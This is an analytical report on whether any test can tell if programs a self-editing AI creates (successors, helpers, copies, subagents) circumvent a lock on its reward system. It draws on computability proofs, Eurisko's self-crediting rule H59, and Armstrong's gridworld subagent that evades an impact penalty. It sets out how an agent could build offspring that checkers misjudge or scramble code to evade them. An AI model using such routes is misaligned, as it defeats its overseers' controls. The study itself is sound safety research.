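# Can Any Test Tell Whether a Created Mind Is a Way Round Its Creator's Reward Lock?

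## What a reward lock is and how a mind could build its way round it

A reward lock is a protection that stops a mind from changing its own reward system or triggering it directly. The reward system is the part of a mind that scores how things are going and steers behaviour towards higher scores. In animals it is a set of brain circuits, and in artificial agents it is usually code that turns information about the world into a number. A mind's makers may install the lock, or a mind that can edit itself may lock its own reward system in advance to prevent itself from tampering with it later. But a mind that can edit itself can usually also write new programs, and one of those might do what the lock forbids. This report asks whether any test could tell such a program from the many harmless ones. The question has no established literature of its own, so the report draws on computability theory,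 program verification, cryptography and research on AI systems that build other systems.

A reward lock guards against wireheading. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses this term for any case in which an agent triggers its reward directly instead of doing the things that were supposed to earn it. His survey of the problem in machines, *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), also gives human examples, including counterfeiting money and cheating in exams. It retells a 1950s experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in the reward area of rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that sent a small current there. The rats pressed the lever without rest and crossed an electrified grid to reach it. They lost all interest in food, water, sleep and sex, and died early.

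The same problem arises in machines that learn by reinforcement, choosing actions to maximise a running total of reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with the information that reaches it. It defines an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if the agent can cause the event and the event raises the reward it observes. An agent that can rewrite its own reward code, and would observe a higher reward by doing so, meets both conditions without any malice or malfunction.

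Such an agent might also tamper with its reward because of how it learns what its goal is. Suppose that people send it a large reward to signal that they are satisfied with some state of the world. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that no observation can refute that conclusion. Some agents would not want to tamper. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, expected almost all self-improving systems to protect their own goals from modification. But a maker who cannot be sure of having built an agent that won't want to tamper has a reason to want a lock.

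### Eurisko and the first lock

Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat of Stanford University conceived in 1976, provides an early example of roughly this kind of lock and of the behaviour that prompted it. The program looked for new ideas in fields such as set theory, chip design and a naval war game by applying heuristics, or rules of thumb. The heuristics were themselves entries in its store of concepts, so one heuristic could examine, alter or generate another. Each entry had a Worth, a number between 0 and 1000 that rose and fell with the entry's record of usefulness. Other things being equal, the program gave priority to rules of higher Worth.

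One of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat recalls examining the rule with some excitement and not seeing at first what was so good about it. Closer monitoring showed that whenever a new conjecture of high Worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually settled on a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify.

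Yampolskiy describes this remedy as separating the reward function's source code from the code that Eurisko could change. This is a reasonable interpretation, but in his article Lenat mentions only protected code and does not specify what the protected level contained.

Yampolskiy quotes a second incident, which he credits to Lenat. When left running overnight, Eurisko was often "dead" by morning. It had changed its own standards of judgement so that making no errors counted as much as making productive discoveries, and it could then meet the new standard by doing nothing for the rest of the night. Lenat's article does not contain this story, but it describes a stranger one. Eurisko created a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible, and that heuristic happened to be one of the first it deleted.

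In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the overnight episode is tampering with the reward function. H59 is closer to tampering with that function's input, since the rule left the scoring procedure unchanged and put false entries into the record used to compute Worth. A lock that covered only the scoring code would have stopped the overnight episode but not H59.

H59 was a new program written by Eurisko, a system that could modify itself, and it survived because it corrupted Eurisko's evaluations, which inflated its score. It arose from a search over possible rules, and there is no sign that Eurisko wrote it in order to corrupt the evaluations. Screening Eurisko's creations for a guilty intention would therefore have found none. The evidence is thin, because it concerns one system and rests largely on its author's recollections. According to LessWrong's entry on Eurisko, the code remained unreleased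 until Lenat's death in 2023.

### Why a lock might not hold

Yampolskiy's survey groups hidden, encrypted and hardwired reward functions together as "inaccessible" ones. He thinks that inaccessibility is likely to work for early systems and for those below human level. Evolution arrived at something similar, he observes, since people and higher animals have had no direct access to the machinery of their own reward. For superintelligent systems, those far beyond human ability, he expects the approach to backfire, and he draws on earlier work by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for the reasons:

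- A system with no access to its reward function may be less capable than one without that restriction.
- A superintelligent system is likely to break any security mechanism that its makers put in place, or to seek access to its reward through a third party.
- A system that realises its designers have limited it on purpose may try to influence the designers by any means necessary.

Yampolskiy offers no experiment or proof for these predictions. The loss of capability might tempt makers to leave off a lock, but it would not open one already in place. Influence over the designers is a more direct threat, because people often form part of the reward process. In Eurisko, protected code could not have stopped a heuristic from gaining reward by appealing to Lenat. After every twelve hours or so of machine time, he went through the program's output, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding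 those he "understood and liked".

The remark about third parties matters most here. Better engineering might prevent a mind from breaking a security mechanism, but it may not help against a third party, because the mechanism restrains only the locked mind. Yampolskiy raises the same objection to utility indifference, Stuart Armstrong's proposal to adjust a system's reward so that it has no preference about whether a particular event happens. He writes that indirect actions and third-party agents could bypass this too. A mind that can write programs can make a third party instead of finding one.

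### Three routes round the lock

In this example, a mind M runs a warehouse's deliveries. Its reward is a score that is supposed to equal the number of parcels delivered that day. A lock L always prevents M from writing to the score or to the code that computes it. M is the creator, and any program or mind it makes, whether a successor, a helper or a copy, is its offspring.

M could write an unlocked successor, a new mind with M's knowledge and aims but without L, then give it control of the warehouse and stop acting. L would be untouched and would still protect M's score, but the successor could set its own score as high as it likes.

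M could instead stay in place and build a helper that acts on M's reward from outside. The helper might be a few lines of code that write to M's score from another computer, or a robot that repeatedly carries the same parcel past the delivery scanner. L blocks only what M does, so it would not stop either helper. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case. An agent receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out that it can design its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always returns the maximum. Their agent makes only the update. If it also wrote a separate program to deliver the update, that program would be a helper of the kind Armstrong discusses as a subagent.

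Finally, M could make a copy of itself without L. The copy would set its score to the maximum and stop work, while M would go on delivering parcels.

The copy, unlike the helper, makes it unclear whose reward the lock was protecting. The helper raises M's own score, which is what L was there to prevent. The copy has a high score, but M's score has not moved, so an M that cares only about its own score had no reason to make the copy. M would have a reason if it regarded the copy as itself, or if it wanted some mind with its memories to enjoy a high score. Whether L failed is also unclear, because that depends on why the makers installed it. L worked if they only wanted to keep M at work, but it failed as soon as the copy started to run if they wanted no mind of M's design to live on counterfeit reward. An unlocked successor can raise the same puzzle, but there the makers at least have a clear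 grievance, since the mind they locked is no longer running the warehouse.

A definition of circumvention therefore has to refer to the lock's purpose as well as its mechanism. As a working definition, an offspring circumvents a lock if it brings about what the lock was meant to prevent. The helper meets this definition, and so does the successor, at least in the warehouse. We can't tell whether the copy does until somebody specifies what L was for.

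The makers might respond by extending L one route at a time, with a rule against outside writes to the score, then a rule against unlocked copies, and so on. Eurisko's record in the naval war game is a warning about this approach. Under the game's rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and staffed them with 101. The first hit reduced the crew to 100 and had no effect on the ship's ability to fight. This was not tampering, since Eurisko left the rules as they were, but it shows how a search can find the gap between a rule and its purpose. Eurisko's fleet won the 1981 national tournament. The organisers then changed the rules, which removed most of the fleet's unusual advantages and opened up others, and a new fleet won in 1982. (Lenat put the credit for the first win at about 60 per cent his and 40 per cent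 the program's.)

### A checker, and some vocabulary

A more general remedy would be to inspect everything that M makes. Suppose that M may not run any offspring Q until a checker C has approved it. C is a procedure that receives a full description of Q and must either approve or refuse it. Q might be a route planner, or it might be a route planner with one extra line that writes to M's score. The makers would like C to approve the first, refuse the second, and judge anything else that M submits equally well. Working out whether such a C is possible requires a few ideas from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what step-by-step procedures can and cannot do.

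A *program* is a finite text of instructions that a machine can carry out, such as "read a number, double it, print the result". Because a program is text, another program can take it as input, so C can examine Q without running it. A program *halts* if it eventually finishes. "Count down from ten to zero, then stop" halts, but "start at zero and keep adding one" does not.

A yes-or-no question is *decidable* if a single procedure answers it correctly for every input and always finishes. Whether a whole number is even is decidable, because checking the last digit is enough. A question is *semi-decidable* if some procedure finishes whenever the answer is yes but may run forever when the answer is no. For example, we can find out whether a program that takes no input ever prints the digit 7 by running it and answering yes if a 7 appears. But a year without a 7 doesn't settle the question, because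 the program may still print one later.

C is *sound* if it never approves an offspring that circumvents the lock, and *complete* if it approves every harmless offspring. Either property is easy to achieve alone. C could be sound by refusing everything, but then M would never get its route planner. Approving everything would make C complete, but would also let through offspring that circumvent the lock. The makers want C to be both sound and complete, and to always reach a verdict.

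The last distinction is between two kinds of property that C might check for. A *syntactic* property can be read off a program's text, while a *behavioural* property depends only on what the program does. "Print 7" and "add 3 to 4 and print the result" both have the behavioural property of printing a 7, but only the second has the syntactic property of containing the word "add". The two kinds are easy to confuse when the subject is a lock. Suppose that C approves any new mind whose text includes a complete copy of L. C can search for that copy quickly and without error, but Q might include every line of L and never execute any of them, in which case the lock would have no effect on what Q does.

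There are four main answers to whether C, or anything else, could do what the makers want. The first is that no checker can be right about every offspring, because whether a program gets round the lock depends on its behaviour, and no procedure can decide such questions for all programs. The second is that the same Q may be harmless in one setting and a way round L in another, so even a perfect reading of its code would not reveal what it is for. The third, more practical, is to have C approve only offspring that come with a proof that they keep the lock, which means refusing even harmless ones that nobody has managed to prove safe. The fourth is to rely less on C and more on the design of M, which its makers would try to build so that it does not want to get round L.

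## The case that no checker can judge every created mind

In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no procedure can work out, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. The argument that no checker can be right about everything M might build comes from this question, known as the halting problem.

To prove this, suppose that some procedure H always answered the question correctly. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p would halt if it received its own text as input. D runs forever if H answers yes and halts if H answers no. When D receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. H is wrong about D, so no such H exists.

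### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result from halting to almost every question about what programs compute. A program computes a *partial function*, which assigns an output to each input on which the program halts and none to the rest. A property of these functions is *trivial* if every computable partial function has it or if none does. According to Rice's theorem, if a property is not trivial, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has that property.

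Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, gives a version for Turing machines, the simple idealised computers that logicians use to represent programs in general. He calls behavioural properties *semantic*, and counts two machines as behaving alike if they compute the same function. Any non-trivial semantic property of machines is undecidable.

Both conditions matter. Fox's example is the property of having exactly *n* states, a state being one of the finitely many internal settings of a Turing machine. The property is non-trivial because some machines have it and others don't, but anyone can decide it by counting. The theorem doesn't apply because two machines with different numbers of states can compute the same function. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) omits the semantic condition and describes the theorem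 as covering any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, which, taken literally, would make it impossible to count states.

Rice's theorem also doesn't cover running time. It treats two route planners that produce the same routes as equivalent, even if one takes a second and the other a year. But whether an offspring gets round L could depend on its speed. If M's score for the day closes at midnight, a fast helper might write to it in time, while a slow helper that computes the same function might miss the deadline. Circumvention is then not strictly a property of the function that the offspring computes, so we can't simply quote Rice's theorem. A direct proof from the halting problem avoids this difficulty. The published arguments of this kind concern harm, alignment and shutdown, so the proof below adapts them to reward locks.

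### An offspring that waits for another program to halt

M can write a route planner, which is harmless, and a helper that writes to M's score from another computer, which circumvents L. Now take any Turing machine T, with its input built in. M can combine the three into a single offspring, Q_T, which works as follows:

1. Plan the next delivery route.
2. Simulate one more step of T.
3. If T has halted, run the helper. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

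M can write Q_T without knowing whether T halts, because only the description of T pasted into the second step changes from one Q_T to another. The simulation is harmless, since it changes nothing outside Q_T's memory. If T never halts, Q_T plans routes forever, but if T halts after a million steps, Q_T plans a million routes and then writes to M's score. So Q_T circumvents the lock if and only if T halts.

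Suppose C were sound and complete and always reached a verdict. To find out whether T halts, we could write Q_T and submit it to C without running it. If T halts, Q_T circumvents the lock, so C will refuse it because C is sound. If T never halts, Q_T is harmless, so C will approve it because C is complete. C's verdict would therefore show whether T halts, whichever T we chose. No procedure can decide this for every T, so no such C exists.

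This proof needs only that Q_T is harmless if T runs forever and gets round the lock if T halts, so circumvention does not have to be semantic in Fox's sense. The proof also works for a lock that is sensitive to timing, because a Q_T that misses one midnight can write to the next day's score.

A panel of experts or an AI system far more capable than M may settle more cases than C, and faster, but neither can settle all of them if the Church–Turing thesis extends to every physical process. The thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that a definite step-by-step method can, and Fox argues for extending it in this way. As far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics governs all physical systems, a quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though very slowly. The thesis is not a theorem, and Fox presents it as a claim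 that depends on evidence about the world.

### What the proof assumes

The proof gives C as much time as it likes, provided that it finishes eventually. In other respects the assumptions favour M:

- **M may submit any program.** The proof requires a Q_T for every T. If C accepted only programs of some restricted form, such as those without open-ended loops, it could turn Q_T away without working out what T does.
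- **Time and memory are unlimited.** T may use any amount of memory, and the question is whether Q_T *ever* circumvents the lock. Real computers are finite, which makes the question decidable in principle for any offspring that runs on one.
- **At least one possible offspring circumvents the lock and at least one is harmless.** Without the helper, C could approve everything and never be wrong. Without the route planner, it could refuse everything.
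- **The surroundings allow circumvention, and continue to allow it.** If nothing outside M can reach the score, the helper fails and Q_T is harmless whatever T does. If the warehouse will close for good in five years, C can simulate five years of Q_T and then give its verdict.

The makers have some control over these conditions. They can tell M what form its programs must take, and they can move the score somewhere the helper cannot reach. But moving the score blocks only the routes they have thought of, and the proof applies again once M has a route they missed.

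### Exposing a guilty offspring and clearing an innocent one

Suppose C can recognise circumvention when it happens, for example as an outside write to M's score. Suppose also that the surroundings are computable, meaning that C can calculate how they respond to anything Q does. C can then run Q in a simulated warehouse and refuse it if circumvention occurs. An offspring that gets round the lock must do so after some finite number of steps, so a long enough simulation will expose it. If chance plays a part in the warehouse, C can work through the possible sequences of chance outcomes, starting with the shortest. Circumvention is therefore semi-decidable, meaning that C can eventually catch any offspring that gets round the lock but may never be able to clear one that doesn't.

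No finite run can show in the same way that an offspring is innocent, because the event may still happen later. Even a very small T can delay it for a long time. Alfonseca and colleagues describe a five-state Turing machine, discovered by Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock in 1989, that halts after 47,176,870 steps. With that machine as T, Q_T would plan more than 47 million routes before it touched M's score. In 2010 Pavel Kropitz found a six-state machine that does halt, but the number of steps it takes has more than 36,000 digits, so no one could simulate it step by step to the end.

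C might clear some offspring by reasoning about them instead of running them. For example, a simple route planner may contain no instruction that could affect the score. But even with unlimited time, no procedure can clear every harmless offspring without also clearing some harmful ones. If one could, we could run it alongside the simulation. Every offspring is either harmless or not, so one of the two would always finish, and together they would form the perfect checker we have already ruled out. Harmlessness is therefore not even semi-decidable. This is a problem for the makers, because C must establish that an offspring is harmless before M may run it.

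The asymmetry depends on what the lock is meant to prevent. If the makers installed L to keep the deliveries going, an unlocked successor defeats that purpose by stopping work for good. No finite run could show that this has happened, because a successor that has been idle for a year might start again tomorrow. Simulation is guaranteed to reveal circumvention only when the circumvention is a recognisable event that happens at a particular moment.

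### The argument in research on AI

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent machine, using a program that is in effect Q_T without the useful work. They divide containment into the harming problem, which is to decide whether running a given program on a given input will harm humans, and the control problem, which is to let the program run only if it won't. Their program, HaltHarm, runs an arbitrary Turing machine and then executes a routine that harms humans. A procedure that solved the harming problem could determine whether HaltHarm ever reaches the routine, and so whether the Turing machine halts.

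This proves that the harming problem is undecidable for programs in general. To apply the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any Turing machine and that its input, the state of the world, includes every input that such a machine could run on. This is the weakest step in their argument, because a machine that is *able* to run any program may never run a dangerous one. The assumption isn't needed for reward locks, because C has to judge arbitrary programs that M writes and submits to it.

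Fox objects to the paper's use of Rice's theorem. He suspects that intelligence depends partly on speed. If so, it is not a semantic property, and Rice's theorem does not show that we can't recognise it. He makes a similar point about containment. A machine might write a secret in its memory, where an observer could read it, and then erase it before producing a harmless output. Another machine could compute the same function without ever writing the secret down. Fox is right that Rice's theorem does not settle such cases, but he does not show that they are decidable, and he suspects that containment is undecidable anyway. His objection does not affect the harming problem, because the proof about HaltHarm relies directly on the halting problem.

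In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the argument to inner alignment, which concerns whether a system actually pursues its makers' objective, assuming they have specified it perfectly. They represent the objective by a judge function, which takes an input and the system's output and returns true or false. The function must reject at least one input-output pair and accept at least one output for every input. These conditions guarantee that both misaligned and aligned systems are possible, just as the helper and the route planner guarantee that some offspring circumvent L and some do not.

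Their proof takes an arbitrary machine and its input and builds a new machine that first simulates that machine on that input. If the simulation halts, the new machine computes an aligned function. If it never halts, the new machine never produces any output, which the proof counts as misaligned. This fits their proposal that the judge function should also require a system to reach a final state in a finite number of steps. But this rule doesn't suit a reward lock that guards only against writes to the score, because an offspring that does nothing leaves the score unchanged. Q_T avoids the problem by making halting trigger the bad behaviour instead of the good.

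Melo and colleagues stress that their result concerns *arbitrary* systems, and they do not conclude that safe AI is impossible. They recommend building systems from components already proven to be aligned.

The closest match to the problem of M's offspring is in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025). An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Nayebi's definition also requires every sub-agent the agent starts to obey shutdown requests, leave the off switch alone and start only corrigible sub-agents, at every future round. With a reward lock, C likewise has to judge everything that could descend from Q as well as Q itself, because Q might never touch M's score and yet write a program that does.

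Nayebi would build agents whose offspring inherit their values word for word, but he worries that an adversary could overwrite those values, and asks whether anyone could then verify the altered agent. His Proposition 4 concerns pairs of an agent and an environment. Let B be any behaviour that violates corrigibility, and let EVERBAD be the set of pairs in which the agent has a nonzero chance of ever doing B. No procedure that always finishes can decide which pairs belong to EVERBAD. To prove this, Nayebi takes an arbitrary program and constructs an agent in a dummy environment that performs one forbidden action if the program halts and otherwise stays idle.

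The same proof covers reward locks if we replace B with an outside write to M's score and use an environment that allows such a write. The proof holds whether M, an adversary or a random process wrote the agent. Pairing agents with environments also accounts for offspring that are harmless only in some settings, but the question remains undecidable even when the environment is fully known and never changes.

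### Would a more powerful overseer help?

Nayebi's Corollary 1 covers overseers with an *oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly answers every question of some kind, even an undecidable kind. Nayebi applies this to proposals for supervising AI systems, such as having two systems debate in front of a judge. He treats the set of valid records that such a method can produce as an oracle and lets agents and environments consult it. An overseer with the same oracle still cannot decide for every such agent whether it ever does B. He concludes that no oversight method of finite power can certify that an agent will be safe for all time.

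The conclusion depends on giving the agents the oracle too. An overseer with an oracle for the halting problem could judge every ordinary Q_T by using it to determine whether T halts. Only offspring that could use the same oracle would escape the overseer's judgment. A perfect checker would therefore need a different kind of computing power from M's offspring, not just more of the kind they had. If Fox is right about physical processes, nobody can build a device with that power.

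The corollary also places the problem in the *arithmetical hierarchy*, which classifies questions by the pattern of "there is" and "for all" needed to state them. "There is a step at which Q writes to the score" is a Σ₁ claim, because it puts a single "there is" in front of something that C can check for any given step. "At every step, Q leaves the score alone" is a Π₁ claim, because it uses a single "for all" instead. Σ₁ questions are exactly the semi-decidable ones. Higher levels alternate between the two phrases, so a Σ₂ claim has the form "there is … such that for all …".

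For an oracle at level Σₖ, Nayebi places the set of agents that ever do B at level Πₖ₊₁. This appears to be a slip. "Ever does B" is a "there is" claim, so the set belongs at Σₖ₊₁. The "for all" formula in his proof describes the complement, the pairs in which the agent *never* does B, which belongs at Πₖ₊₁. Without an oracle, the corrected level is Σ₁, which agrees with the finding that simulation can reveal an offspring that does B. If the level were Π₁, a finite run could show that an offspring never does B, but not that it does. The mistake does not affect the proof that the question is undecidable.

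### All programs, or just this one?

The usual objection to these arguments is that they concern all programs, while the makers only have to judge the one that M has submitted. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, raises this objection against Alfonseca and colleagues. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict, and engineers routinely work out the consequences of far more complicated programs. The same objection came up in *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, a forum thread about whether one agent could learn another's properties by reading its source code, where a reply pointed out that a program consisting only of "return 0" provably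 halts.

The objection is logically correct. Undecidability is never a property of a single program. For any one offspring, either "always approve" or "always refuse" gives the right verdict, although we may not know which. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that some programs are predictable. They add that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety and are still confident, for practical purposes, that none is a troublesome case.

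But this confidence depends on who writes the programs. An engineer who wants to pass a check has good reason to write code that the checker can analyze, and to rewrite any part that it can't. CSER's response says that writing a program that is unpredictable in principle "takes deliberate effort", and suggests that engineers could design an advanced AI system so that it never runs arbitrary subroutines. In the warehouse, however, M writes the offspring and may have a reason to make them unpredictable.

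The effort can be small. Let T be a program of a few lines that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. A conjecture that goes back to a letter Christian Goldbach wrote in 1742 implies that there is no such number, and it went unproved for more than two centuries. Yet C would need a proof of the conjecture to justify approving Q_T, and a disproof to show that Q_T is guilty.

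Submitting this Q_T would be a gamble for M, which gets the higher score only if the conjecture is false. M would do better with an offspring whose later behaviour M knows but C can't work out, perhaps because M has scrambled the code. Every C that always reaches a verdict must be wrong about at least one Q_T, since it would otherwise solve the halting problem. If M has the text of such a C, M can also build an offspring that C will misjudge, because the offspring computes C's verdict on itself and then does the opposite.

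M doesn't have to intend any of this. Suppose M generates thousands of candidate programs, submits them all, and keeps whichever approved ones raise its score most. If C sometimes approves an offspring that gets around the lock, this search will tend to find it. Eurisko's H59, the rule that credited itself with other rules' discoveries, emerged from a search of roughly this kind.

Any such selection also undermines the reassurance from Alfonseca and colleagues, who suggest that in the best case an approximate checker could have an arbitrarily small error rate, though never zero. An error rate is an average over some collection of programs. A checker that misjudges one program in a billion is excellent if the programs arrive at random, but it is wrong every time if M keeps submitting that one. For this reason, Yampolskiy (2020) concentrates on the worst case in *On Controllability of AI*,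 as people do in cryptography and in games against an opponent. He accepts, however, that we can fully verify a simple program that plays noughts and crosses.

M may still be unable to get round the lock, because C can refuse any offspring it cannot judge, including the one that depends on Goldbach's conjecture. M then gains nothing by submitting hard cases, but C may also refuse useful programs. If the conjecture is true, that Q_T is a harmless route planner, which would have planned deliveries forever without touching M's score.

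## The case that the purpose of a created mind is not in its program

Even if C could predict everything an offspring would ever do, the makers would still have to tell C which offspring to refuse, and a program's text may not be enough to decide that. The same few lines can be harmless in one warehouse but a way round L in another, and two minds may write them for different reasons, one innocently and the other to cheat. Researchers trying to restrict what an agent's creations may do met a version of this problem early, when they tried to define a creation.

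### What counts as a creation

Stuart Armstrong, who proposed utility indifference, uses the word *subagent* for anything an AI creates to carry out its task. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), he describes how subagents defeat many kinds of restrictions. An AI limited to a certain number of computer cycles can use some of them to build a subagent without that limit. An AI confined to a sealed computer can stay there while working to create an unconfined copy of itself. Switching off the original AI achieves little once its subagents are carrying out its task.

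Armstrong thinks it is almost impossible to define a subagent, which makes it hard to apply the obvious remedy of banning subagents or restricting them too. A corporation might be a subagent, and so might an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. A sufficiently infectious meme could turn all of us into subagents. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be conceptual art or a slow computer.

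Armstrong's best idea is that subagents are intelligences that plan and react to events. If a subagent existed, a meteor heading for Earth might have little effect on the future, because the subagent would divert it. He gives two reasons why this fails as a definition. An AI that had to avoid making subagents would program its creations not to react in whatever way the definition described. Other agents could also upset the test. For example, an alien on an asteroid might transform the solar system only if it detected no subagent on Earth. A few months later, in *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), he put the first point more generally, writing that any imperfect definition is an excuse to build a subagent that skirts the definition's limits.

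Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, met the same problem when designing an agent that accepts correction. His simulated agent manages a car factory and should stop making petrol cars when people press a button. It can also build a second petrol-car assembly line, run by a sub-agent that either obeys a stop signal or ignores it. Both kinds of sub-agent cost the same to build, and one version of the agent was indifferent between them. Holtman fixed this by adding a large penalty for any situation in which the agent could not achieve a minimum score after the button press. But the fix has no effect on a sub-agent that makes only petrol engines, because the score counts only complete cars.

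A penalty for any unstoppable sub-agent "originally created by the agent" would cover the engines, if someone could define that phrase without leaving loopholes. Holtman's test case is a hobby club that the agent starts and subsidises, where people have fun building petrol engines for the agent's cars. When the button is pressed, the agent will probably end the subsidy. It is less clear whether the agent may also disband the club, or whether it must stop the members if they then start another with their own money. Holtman suggests that property rights might be a good starting point for drawing the boundary, so that "stop" would apply to the parts of the world the agent owns. That boundary would be clear, but it would be in the wrong place for a reward lock, because M could give its helper away and the helper would go on writing to M's score.

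### How a subagent avoids a penalty

In 2020 Armstrong worked through an example in a gridworld, a simulated floor of squares on which robots move. The example uses an *impact penalty*, a deduction that discourages an agent from changing the world too much or gaining too much power. This is only an analogue of a reward lock, because the agent never tampers with its reward system. But like L, the penalty applies to one particular agent, and that agent escapes it by building another.

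The agent moves one square per turn and wants a robot, either itself or another, to step on a blue button. This earns a reward of 1, but only once. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards worth less, so that pressing the button after *n* turns is worth γⁿ. A red button elsewhere on the floor provides the measure of the agent's power. Each turn, the penalty calculation works out how well the agent could do if it abandoned its task and headed for the red button. If the button is *d* turns away, the answer is γᵈ. The agent starts eight turns away, so if it had done nothing, the answer would have stayed at γ⁸. The penalty is the amount by which the agent exceeds that baseline:

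penalty = max(0, γᵈ − γ⁸)

The agent incurs no penalty as long as it stays at least eight turns from the red button, but the short route to the blue button passes closer than that. If the penalty has enough weight, the best the agent can do by itself is follow a winding corridor, which takes 28 turns and earns γ²⁸.

However, the parts for a second robot lie beside the agent, which can assemble them into a subagent that goes straight to the blue button in 9 turns. If building takes *k* turns, the reward is γ to the power of *k* + 9, so the subagent is worth building whenever *k* is less than 19. Armstrong gives no values for γ or *k*. If γ is 0.95 and building takes 10 turns, the winding route is worth 0.95²⁸, or about 0.24, and building the subagent is worth 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.38.

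The subagent passes right next to the red button on its way. If the agent had been there instead, it would have incurred a penalty of 0.95 − 0.95⁸, or about 0.29, before weighting. The subagent's position adds no penalty because *d* is the *agent's* distance from the red button, and the agent is still at its starting point.

This works only if the agent gives up some control. If the subagent would obey a shout of "go south", the agent could have the red button pressed in one turn, and the penalty would apply. To avoid a penalty during construction, the agent builds the subagent without legs, fixes its program permanently, and adds the legs last. Under that program, the subagent does nothing until it sees that the agent is not heading for the red button. The penalty is always calculated as if the agent *were* heading there, in which case the subagent would stand still and make no difference.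 In reality the agent stays where it is, so the subagent sets off.

The subagent is still partly constrained. If its only route crossed the red button, the agent could get the button pressed just by waiting, and the penalty would rise as the subagent approached. So the penalty still prevents the red button from being pressed, but it no longer prevents a robot from getting into a position to press it.

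The makers of L might learn from this and extend the lock to everything under M's command. M could then do what Armstrong's agent does and build a helper that ignores M's commands. M would lose little if all it wanted from the helper was a higher score.

Another repair would be to count the subagent's abilities as well as the agent's. Armstrong answers that a subagent may have no abilities in the relevant sense. It could be a brainless machine that only goes straight ahead, or even a boulder that the agent has set rolling. We can't sensibly ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn towards the red button. But a robot's fixed program stops it from turning, as momentum stops the boulder, and Armstrong asks how the two cases differ.

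He also points out that the agent may not need a subagent. If it could make itself unable to turn while walking, it could pass the red button itself without gaining the power to press it. The other extreme is a subagent with the original agent sealed inside it. The subagent has promised to obey the agent in circumstances that will never arise, and it is really the same agent with fewer restrictions, much like M's unlocked successor.

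### Judging the world instead of the agent

One reader of Armstrong's analysis compared the problem to deciding who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase. The answer depends on many things, including the son's age, and the reader suspected that a robust penalty would need some of the same complexity. Alexander Turner, who helped devise the type of penalty used in the gridworld, replied that responsibility is a "red herring" in measuring impact, because the broken vase matters equally whoever broke it.

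This is a good reply if the question is how much has changed, but Turner's penalty measures what an agent can attain. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), he had rejected the view that impact is primarily a change in the state of the world. The calculation has to specify which agent it is about. Although it does not mention responsibility, it therefore still depends on a boundary between the agent and everything else, and the subagent is outside that boundary.

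Victoria Krakovna, who works on similar penalties, suggested comparing states of the world. Suppose one of the goals in the calculation is to reach any state except the one just before the agent builds its subagent. If the agent does nothing, the world stays in that state. If it builds the subagent and then does nothing, the world enters a different state at least once, so the penalty applies. Armstrong, in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, objected that this requires a general way of identifying subagents, which he feels is unsolvable. He added that the penalty for building a subagent also has to exceed the penalty for other useful actions, and that a subagent with fine control over the measured quantities might keep it below the penalty for almost anything else the agent could do.

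Krakovna answered that the calculation needs to recognise only the starting state, not whether a state contains a subagent. The penalty would then reflect whatever the subagent did in an *inaction rollout*, a projection of several turns in which the agent does nothing.

Armstrong was not persuaded that rollouts solve the problem. In his full analysis, the subagent watches the agent and behaves well only while the agent follows the policy assumed in the projection. But he concedes that this trick fails if the projection assumes inaction and the agent does stay inactive. The subagent then cannot distinguish the projection from reality, so it has to behave acceptably in both. This is a limited gain for Krakovna's side, because the subagent faces roughly the same constraints as in the gridworld, where it still took the short route.

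Krakovna's argument is stronger for penalties that never refer to the agent's abilities. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call a measure *indexical* if it depends on what the agent itself can attain. They summarise Armstrong's results as showing that subagents can get round an indexical measure that discourages gaining ability, but not one that discourages losing it. A non-indexical measure might compare a long list of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, with what they would otherwise have been. Naiff and Goel consider it irrelevant to such a measure whether a subagent exists. Armstrong agrees if the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted. But he finds that if the baseline is reset every turn, an agent that builds a subagent and then does nothing incurs no further penalty, whatever the subagent does.

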